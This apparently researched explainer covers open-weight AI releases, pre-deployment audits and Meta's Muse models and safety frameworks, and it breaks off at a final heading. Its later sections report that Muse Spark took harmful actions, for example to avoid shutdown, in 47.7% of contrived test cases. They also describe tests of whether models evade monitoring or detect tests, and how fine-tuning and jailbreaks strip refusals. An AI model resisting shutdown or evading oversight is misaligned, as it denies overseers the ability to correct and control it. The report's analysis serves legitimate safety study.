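# Open-weight AI models and audits before release: Meta's practice and the calls for oversight

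## What is an open-weight release, and what is a pre-deployment audit?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders use it through an app or a paid connection. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released both open-weight and closed models.

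A pre-deployment audit is an examination of a model by someone other than its developer, completed before the model is released. Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on such audits and also tend to assume that the developer can monitor the model after release and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can do that once other people have copied the model's weights.

### What a developer can publish

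A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program. The program splits the user's text into fragments called tokens and converts them into numbers. It then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

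To run a model on their own computer, a person needs the weights, the tokenizer (the part that cuts up the text), a description of the architecture (which operations happen in which order) and code that carries out those operations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with these items, so that an outsider can feed in any text and get the model's full set of probabilities back. If the code is missing, other developers can write it themselves or have a chatbot write it, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The weights are much harder to replace, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts.

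Besides the weights, a developer can publish the training code, the training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and documentation. An open-weight release normally includes the weights, code to run them, a licence and some documentation, but not the training code or data. The documentation can be thin. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) says that many technical reports give little information on where the training data came from, and that outsiders often cannot reproduce the published test results.

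The missing parts matter most to someone who wants to rebuild a model or find out why it turned out as it did. The research institute Ai2 released its language model Olmo with the full training data and checkpoints, so researchers could insert new facts into the data and observe when the model memorised and forgot them. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites this experiment as impossible with weights alone. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents another of these fuller releases, with weights and training code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a list of every dataset.

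People often call all of these models "open source", a label that has long been disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0. A developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It may withhold data that it cannot share, as long as it describes that data. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, considers this far too lax. He argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open once its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer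 withholds, because, it argues, many of the risks people worry about begin when a developer gives up exclusive control of the weights. This last definition is the useful one for a question about audits and recalls, since publishing the training data makes a model easier to study but doesn't make it easier to take back.

The licence sets legal terms but gives the developer no technical control over how the weights are used. Terms can differ within one model family. Alibaba put a permissive licence on the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. (Parameters here are the weights.) Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers weights, which are data rather than program code.

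### Why nobody can read the weights as source code

The weights file of an open model contains no rules that a person could recognise, so users can't look up how the model works by reading it. Many people believe they can, and AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) describes open models as a way to "download the rules that govern how an AI system behaves". Someone who opens the source code of a tax program can find the line that sets the rate, read it and change it. No programmer wrote a similar line to make a language model decline a question about explosives, because that behaviour came out of training and depends on a great many weights at once.

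Reading through the larger Qwen model's file at one number a second would take about 76,000 years and would give the reader no better idea of what the model does when someone asks it for malware.

A person who holds a model's weights can record every intermediate number the model computes for a given input, alter some of them and watch the output change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a proof of concept in which such tools helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour, but it also describes these methods as uncommon and not known to perform as well as other ways of testing. The holder of the weights therefore still learns about a model mainly by running it, much as the user of a closed model does, but can also change the model and run it unmonitored as often as the hardware allows.

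### From internal use to a download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the ways of releasing a model by how much access outsiders get, from fully secret to fully public. Where the model runs matters for oversight. When someone types a question into a hosted chatbot, the text goes to the host's computers, where the host can record it under the user's account, screen it before it reaches the model, and screen the answer before the user sees it. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer receives none of this text and so can't record or screen it.

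| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or a demonstration | Log all use, change the model, delete it |
| Hosted app, such as Midjourney | Questions and answers through one interface | Log use, ban accounts, add filters, patch the model for everyone, withdraw it |
| Programming interface (API), as for Claude 4 | The same, from inside their own software | All of the above, and cap the number of requests |
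| API with fine-tuning, as for GPT-5 | A customised version on the host's machines | All of the above |
| Gated download | The file, after an application or signed terms | Refuse new applicants, pursue breaches of the terms |
| Open download, such as Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 | The file | Publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one |
| Fully open release, such as Olmo | The file, the training code and the data | The same as for an open download |

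The developer loses nearly all control between the fourth row and the fifth. Gating a download offers limited protection because the developer vets each applicant once and cannot see where the file goes next. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, though still a barrier. Weights can also leak when a developer starts with hosted access. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

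Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down after release, which puts off many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. A developer can also release a repaired model but cannot make people switch to it. Whoever runs a copy becomes responsible for supplying filters and monitoring. Microsoft and NVIDIA told corporate customers in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

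The table makes the difference between open and closed weights look a little sharper than it is. The largest open models need hardware that few people own, and *Beyond Release* (2025) stresses that many researchers may be unable to use a model even after it is published. Many users instead rent access from a hosting company, which can log their activity and ban them like any other host. This does little to restrain a user who has a reason to avoid being logged and can afford the hardware. Closed weights could also be stolen, though no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

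### Safeguards, fine-tuning and distillation

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, for example by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests or by removing dangerous material from the training data. They build others around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. A downloaded copy of the model includes only the trained-in safeguards, because the others operate on the developer's server.

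Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. It changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. The same procedure, with different examples, can train a model to stop refusing requests, so safeguards added through training protect a downloaded model less well than a hosted one.

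Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so some of a model's abilities can be copied even if its developer keeps the weights secret. Distillation is hard to prove. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation in general, but no evidence that K3 was trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Mythos model.

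### Four choices that define an audit

The word "audit" covers very different exercises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities that an audit can combine. Verification checks whether a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used, is true. Evaluation measures or analyses a property, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack. An audit's value depends on who carries it out, what they can see and when, and what they can do about their findings.

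The examiner may be a private firm, a non-profit such as METR, or a government body. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers, and Britain's is the AI Security Institute. Independence is difficult because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings, since their auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. A government examiner does not depend on clients for revenue, but most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the expertise.

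Access ranges from black-box, where the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the auditor also gets the weights and internal states. It can extend to training records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often just that of an ordinary user. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can do yet.

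Before release, an examiner could test a checkpoint halfway through training, or the final model a few days before launch, when there is little time to fix anything. Some harms show up only in use, so Solaiman wants audits both before and after deployment. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding about a hosted system can go out of date within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the system.

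Examiners also differ in their power to delay a release. Some can only report privately to the developer or publish their findings, while others, such as drug regulators, can hold up the release until the developer fixes the problem. The United States made drug approval before sale mandatory after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. AI auditors had no such power at the end of 2025. Participation was voluntary, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what reached the public. AFP reported that the review process President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that August that even a one-month delay could add "significant risk to American leadership". A review with the power to delay a release will sometimes cause a delay of that length, but a developer in a hurry can ignore a review without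 that power.

A developer's own evaluation may involve the same tests as an audit but lack its independence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber harm, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" capability level that OpenAI treats as dangerous. Outside reviewers also looked at this safety work, so the case falls between a self-evaluation and an independent audit. Developers usually know their systems best, which is a reason to let them do the testing, but they are also under pressure from launch dates and competitors. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

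After a model is released, thousands of people may try things that a small team never thought of, but what their findings can achieve depends on who holds the weights. If a user finds a way to get weapons advice out of a hosted model, the developer can add a filter that afternoon, ban the account and, at worst, switch the model off, so it can still correct a flaw that an audit missed. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't remove the flaw from their copies. An audit before an open-weight release therefore comes before a decision that the developer can't reverse. Brundage and colleagues restrict their proposal to closed-weight models and state that only part of it applies to open ones.

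## What has Meta opened, what has it kept closed, and why?

From 2023 to 2025 Meta let outsiders download the weights of its main language models, including the strongest. In 2026 it began to keep its strongest models closed and sell access to them through its own services, while publishing the weights of weaker ones. Mark Zuckerberg defends wide access to AI on balance-of-power grounds, but parts of his argument imply that Meta should be more open than it is.

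### The Llama years

Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

After that Meta opened its models on purpose. Llama 2, released in July 2023, had a licence that let most businesses use it for free, though a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta first. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was then Meta's best model. In a letter released alongside it, Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would give more people the benefits of AI and stop power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune,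 2025). His business reason was that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away wouldn't undercut its revenue.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many people. Users reported uneven quality and bugs, which Meta blamed on software problems during the rollout, according to Particle News' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking, where it did well, but people could not download that version.

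Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work. He set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited Alexandr Wang to lead it as part of a $14 billion investment in the data company Scale AI, as Griffin reports in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), in which he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Fortune contrasted this caution with his enthusiasm the year before.

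### The Muse models

The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) presents it as the first of a family of models that can work with images as well as text and use other software. People could use it in Meta's apps, and a small number of developers got access through an API. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but also reported a post in which Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models.

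Four months later, on 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that run on the user's own machine. Meta distilled it from Muse, so anyone could download some of what the larger model had learned. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares it with two open models of about the same size. Glimmer did better than Google's Gemma 4 on most tests and about as well overall as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. It scored 75.5 to Qwen's 62.5 on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, but 65.9 to Qwen's 75.6 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the operation of ordinary desktop software.

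Meta said at the time that it also intended to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reported. On Monday 12 October, it released Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them its most capable models and offers no download. Customers reach Muse Wonder through Meta's API or its coding tool, Muse Code, and only Muse Code subscribers get the Full version. Three days later, Meta published the weights of that version of Muse Spark, called Muse Spark Open, which people could download from Hugging Face and from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

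The Wonder models are far more capable than Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the usual benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He doesn't rank Muse Spark Open first even among open models.

### What it takes to run Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token. It contains many separate blocks of parameters, and a small part of the network selects which blocks to use for each token. All 816 billion parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may use different blocks.

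According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can have about a terabyte, or little more than one byte per weight. Developers commonly use two bytes per weight in training, so the desktop copy has to store the weights less precisely.

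This is practical because Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. The chip can read 1.2 terabytes of memory a second. At one byte per weight, it needs about 35 milliseconds to read 42 billion weights and about two-thirds of a second to read all 816 billion. Ignoring other delays, Muse Spark Open could therefore produce more than 20 tokens a second, compared with one or two for a model of the same size that used every weight for every token.

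Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) notes that this is still significant computing power. Most households won't own two such machines, but a small company, a university department or a determined individual might. Glimmer needs much less. It runs uncompressed on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and compressed versions fit on smaller machines.

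### A close relative of a closed model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model from an enormous amount of text and other data. The second, called post-training, teaches the base model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers on the website of the programming toolkit PyTorch. The open model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released in closed form in August.

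Meta gave the open version additional safety training because it has to resist misuse without the filters that surround a hosted model. Lambert estimates that the open version scores only about one point below Muse Spark 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model because it scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which came out earlier, but Lambert thinks 1.2 is the right comparison.

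People can continue the post-training themselves, and Meta's engineers added support for this to their training software, TorchTitan, on the day of the release. They can't reproduce Muse Spark 1.3 this way, because they lack the data and methods Meta used, but they start from the same foundation. They have no such starting point for Muse Wonder, because Meta has published nothing built on its base model. Meta says this base model is larger and stronger, and that Wonder's post-training carries over better to unfamiliar tasks as a result.

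### Standing and licence

Meta says Muse Spark Open is the most capable American open-weight model and that it matches, and in some cases beats, the leading Chinese ones. Lambert agrees with the first claim but is less convinced by the second. Among Chinese models, he places it above GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind both GLM 5.3 and the three-month-old Kimi K3. He still thinks the week's releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, which the American company Reflection announced the same week, he counts more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one.

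Meta's two open models come with very different terms.

| | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 816 billion, 42 billion active |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Large businesses | Free to use it | Need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| Labelling | Keep the licence and copyright notices | Display "Built with Muse" on products |
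| Forbidden uses | None in the licence | Those listed in an acceptable use policy |
| The model's outputs | No conditions | The same conditions as the model |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that many companies know, whereas Meta wrote the Muse Model License itself. The table follows Lambert's summary of the Muse terms, which gives the revenue threshold as $20 million a month across a company's entire business. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause for businesses that sell access to models, with a much lower threshold of $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026). Lambert says developers use such clauses to secure a share of the revenue when other companies host their models.

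The conditions extend to outputs, so a developer can't be sure it may train another model on Muse Spark Open's answers. The acceptable use policy also means the model isn't open source in the traditional sense, because an open-source licence can't forbid particular uses. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms. He writes that almost nobody complies with "Built with" labels, that no court has tested the licence, and that Meta will probably pursue only egregious breaches. The ban on harmful uses may deter a company with lawyers, but it seems unlikely to stop criminals.

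### Does the balance-of-power argument favour open weights?

Zuckerberg set out his case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, the day Glimmer came out. He argues that people want different and often incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. It couldn't be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it. For safety, he therefore relies on people, companies and branches of government to keep one another in check, which works only as long as none is far more powerful than the rest.

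He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superhuman ability to hack could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and repair weak points. As evidence, he says Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to deal with a security incident that summer. He writes that the "most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

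This argument is about relative strength, so it matters which model people get. Suppose one side in the lawsuit has Muse Wonder and the other has Muse Spark Open. The second side is better off than it would be with no AI, but its legal help is still weaker than its opponent's. If the aim is balance, everyone should have the strongest model.

That alone doesn't mean everyone should have its weights. The lawsuit is just as fair if both sides rent their lawyer from Meta and can afford the same service. Zuckerberg seems to have this kind of access in mind for most people. The essay promises free versions for billions of users but says only that Meta will resume releasing "some" open models. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports a September interview in which he again favoured wide access without opening everything. He criticised labs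 for training more advanced models and "not even releasing them". Meta had a good answer to that criticism in October, because paying customers could use Muse Wonder.

But Meta still controls any model it rents out, and sets the price. In the same interview, Zuckerberg said his bigger fear was that a few labs or individuals would control such powerful technology. Hosted access does little about that, because customers escape the host's control only by having their own copy. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, puts his criticism of the essay under the heading "A terminal to the king's computer". Zuckerberg's argument supports hosted access if the danger is that too few people can use strong AI, but if the danger is that too few people control it, the argument supports publishing the weights of the strongest model, which Meta hasn't done.

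Meta's essay also gives some support to opening only weaker models. Zuckerberg says that those who protect society against criminals and terrorists must always have the advantage, through more computing power and in some cases through more advanced models. Publishing a second-tier model and reserving the best one for defenders would meet that condition. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and the strongest AI would end up with a few labs and government agencies, which is the concentration he warns against.

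His point about computing power raises a further difficulty, because two people with the same weights can still be very unequal. Someone with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model, while someone with two Mac Studios can run one. Zuckerberg takes this worry much further when he discusses AI systems that improve themselves. He writes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and outweigh everyone else combined. A downloadable model from a few months earlier would do little to offset that. His remedy, which doesn't depend on open weights, is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity between them that people can direct most of the world's AI.

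Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after the model's closed release. People who rely on the open version were therefore behind by a margin he considers important, and Meta had widened it by launching Muse Wonder three days before it published the weights.

The lawsuit is also an unusually favourable example, since the two lawyers work directly against each other. Giving everyone the same model protects people less when one person uses it to design a pathogen. Others may use it to design a treatment, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute the treatment. Zuckerberg discusses biology separately, relying on controls over physical materials and faster approval of new medicines. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done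 so on a significant scale. If harmful cases emerge, he says, society should adjust its strategy.

Critics have also questioned the choice he presents between an elite that controls superintelligence and a company that distributes it to everyone. Daly calls this a false choice and lists alternatives, including independent audits, regulation of high-risk uses and liability when products cause harm. All of these could apply to a widely available model. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, objects to building superintelligence at all. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to human "replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to bring about a pause.

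### Safety and money

Wang has given a safety reason for closed models that isn't part of the balance-of-power argument. He told Bloomberg in June that Meta's old approach to openness no longer suited its most advanced models, according to a summary by Particle News. He said Meta kept Muse Spark closed after early training pointed to elevated risks, including biological ones.

In an essay published two months later, Zuckerberg criticises labs that keep powerful models for themselves and "rationalize" it as responsibility. He and Wang can both be right if Zuckerberg meant labs that let nobody outside use a model, since Muse Spark was available in Meta's apps throughout. Wang's reason is harder to reconcile with Meta's decision to publish the weights of a later Muse Spark in October. Meta says that it added safety training and that the model passed the company's own tests. That may be a good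 answer, but only if the safety training still works after other people fine-tune the model.

Commercial interest would also explain why Meta opens some models and keeps others closed. Zuckerberg's business case from 2024 no longer holds, because Meta now sells access to models. It charges developers for Muse Wonder and plans to offer the model first to paying users of its personal assistant, also called Muse. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes subscriptions as a possible new source of income to offset the company's heavy spending on AI. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an interview with Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models.

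Publishing Muse Wonder's weights would put some of that income at risk, because other companies could host the model and compete with Meta on price. This happened quickly with Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. Willison found that by 27 July seven providers were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. Meta's licences are consistent with a concern about such competition. The licence for Muse Spark Open, which is good enough for a hosting company to build a business on, has a revenue clause, while the licence for Glimmer, a small model with plenty of free rivals, does not.

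Meta could also gain from openness. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually appear first. An American model nearly as good as Kimi K3 could therefore become very popular, and developers who build on it may later pay for Meta's hosted models.

So far, Meta's behaviour fits both explanations. A company worried about misuse would hold back a new model while testing it and training in more safeguards, and a company worried about revenue would hold it back until it had something better to sell. Meta had done both by the time it published Muse Spark Open. Outsiders may learn more from how Meta handles Muse Wonder. Wang told Griffin that his team has already begun work on larger models, so Wonder will eventually stop being Meta's best product. If Meta publishes Wonder's weights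 soon after a successor goes on sale, protecting revenue will look like the main reason for the delay. If Meta still refuses when other companies give away equally capable models, it will have little revenue left to protect, and Wang's explanation will be easier to believe.

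## How does Meta test a model before opening its weights, and who checks the result?

Meta tests its own models, and its executives decide whether to release them. Outsiders also examined the closed model Muse Spark, but they had no vote on whether to launch it. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it announced that the model had met the company's safety thresholds but did not name any outside testers.

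Those thresholds come from Meta's scaling framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them, and since 2025 Meta has revised its framework in ways that matter for open models.

### The 2025 rules and the 2026 rules

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 and said it expected to update it. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control, when people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Both versions have three levels of risk.

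| Risk level | What puts a model there under the 2026 rules | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Its deployment could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Further development alone could contribute substantially, or deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and no safeguard would fix this | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

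A threat scenario is a specific route to a catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills carrying out a complex biological procedure. In 2025 Meta mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, which it defines as being the essential controlling factor in it. Under the new rules a model only has to be a material factor, so it reaches the high level more easily.

Meta has relaxed its response to a high risk rating. It can now release a high-risk model if it adds safeguards and confirms that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change may be smaller than it appears in the table, if Meta would also have re-rated a repaired model under the old rules. But the new rule relies heavily on safeguards, and an open model has fewer of them.

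### How a model gets its rating

The framework applies to any model that Meta trains with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, that seems likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than existing models, or that is likely to match a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Small open models can easily fall below the computing threshold. For example, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach it, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so only its abilities could bring it under the framework.

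Early in development, Meta predicts what the model will be able to do, plans how to release it, and picks comparable models to measure it against. Meta then tests a version without safeguards to find the baseline risk. It keeps some of these tests from the teams that train the model, which makes it harder for them to fit the model to the tests, even by accident.

Meta starts its cybersecurity testing with self-contained puzzles in which the model has to break into a single weakly defended machine or find a hidden string of text. The model gets ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and requires no further tests. This threshold is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try would solve it within ten tries about 75% of the time.

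If a model does better, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk until it has run more realistic tests. The model keeps that rating if, for instance, it takes over a simulated corporate network without setting off the standard alarms, or writes a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta also checks whether AI could remove whatever currently limits large-scale fraud.

Chemical and biological risk is harder to reduce to one score. Meta considers whether the model could help people with little skill make known weapons, experts make more destructive ones, or a group with extensive resources develop a new biological agent. It compares the model's results with those of human experts and judges the risk.

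Meta does give numbers for its test of the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support work on biological weapons, its example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% when the questioner uses typical attacks to get round refusals. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five plain questions and three in five from someone who had looked up such attacks. Meta says it may require higher percentages where the risk is greater.

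To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tests whether a model could make safety tests unreliable or escape monitoring while in use. It first checks for basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or doing a second, conflicting task without much loss of performance on the main one. Meta gives models with these abilities harder tests, including whether they can recognise a test and change their behaviour undetected.

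After adding safeguards to a model, Meta tests them by attacking them, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, make that decision. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he is responsible for releasing them as well as for withholding them when necessary. Employees who think Meta has broken its own rules can complain anonymously, but these complaints go to an internal governance team and the same two executives.

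### What Meta adds for open weights

The thresholds are the same for open and closed models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes one set of standards for downloads, API access and models that people can use only in Meta's apps. But Meta has to plan for a more capable attacker when it releases the weights. Someone using a hosted model can try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals, but someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model.

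If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, the framework also commits the company to training the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an outsider could make it. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has never learned to refuse, shows only what the model can already do. That version might fail a virology test because it lacks specialised knowledge that an outsider could supply with a modest set of examples.

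The safeguards, too, have to withstand an attacker who can retrain the model, but Meta doesn't give a separate pass mark for this. The BioTIER figures cover attacks in general, and it isn't clear what 40% would mean for a downloaded model, since an attacker who removes its refusals can share the altered copy.

A high rating also requires Meta to protect the weights from theft, which is pointless if it then publishes them. These rules therefore allow an open release of a high-risk model only if something inside the weights lowers the risk and keeps it down after fine-tuning. This is a demanding standard if Meta applies it as written.

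### The evidence for the closed Muse Spark

Muse Spark reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before Meta added safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states this cautiously, saying the company couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to at least one threat scenario. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

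Meta also tested Muse Spark on the practical obstacles to acquiring, making and delivering a weapon. It scored 66.7 on the chemical tasks, 50.0 on the biological ones and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Meta gave the same tests to three open models, which it didn't name. The strongest of them scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0, so in April anyone could already download a model that did about as well as Muse Spark on two of the three.

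In cybersecurity, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on its first try. With ten tries, it would almost certainly have passed 75% in some category, the threshold that triggers the harder tests. It scored zero on the ten more complex scenarios of CyScenarioBench, and Meta rated its cyber risk as moderate or lower.

Meta gave loss of control the same rating, though one result was close to a limit. The Agentic Misalignment test measures how often a model working on its own in a contrived situation takes harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept for models with certain abilities. Meta published that figure the day before it launched Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the limit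 before or after seeing the score. However, Meta considered the model too limited in other ways to be dangerous.

To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained the model to refuse and added systems that detect persistent misuse and track users' behaviour over long periods. Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused or answered safely on BioTIER 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta AI scored 99.4% on a similar test about chemical agents.

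These scores are for Meta AI with its filters on, so they don't show how often the model would refuse without them, which is what matters when people download the weights. Meta reports some results for the model without filters, and they vary a lot. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got the model to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, a higher rate than for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded only 9.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the four models. Meta AI's filters reduced that rate only to 8.2%, so nearly all the protection came from the model itself.

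Filters also block harmless questions. Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity without filters, and 30.3% in Meta AI's default mode. Someone who wants to test their own company's defences might reasonably prefer the model without filters.

Meta did not test what would happen if someone fine-tuned Muse Spark for harm, because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. It also put off a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon, because people could use the model only in Meta's own apps. Both choices make sense for a closed model, but they leave the report without the tests that an open release would have needed most.

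### What Meta has shown for Muse Spark Open

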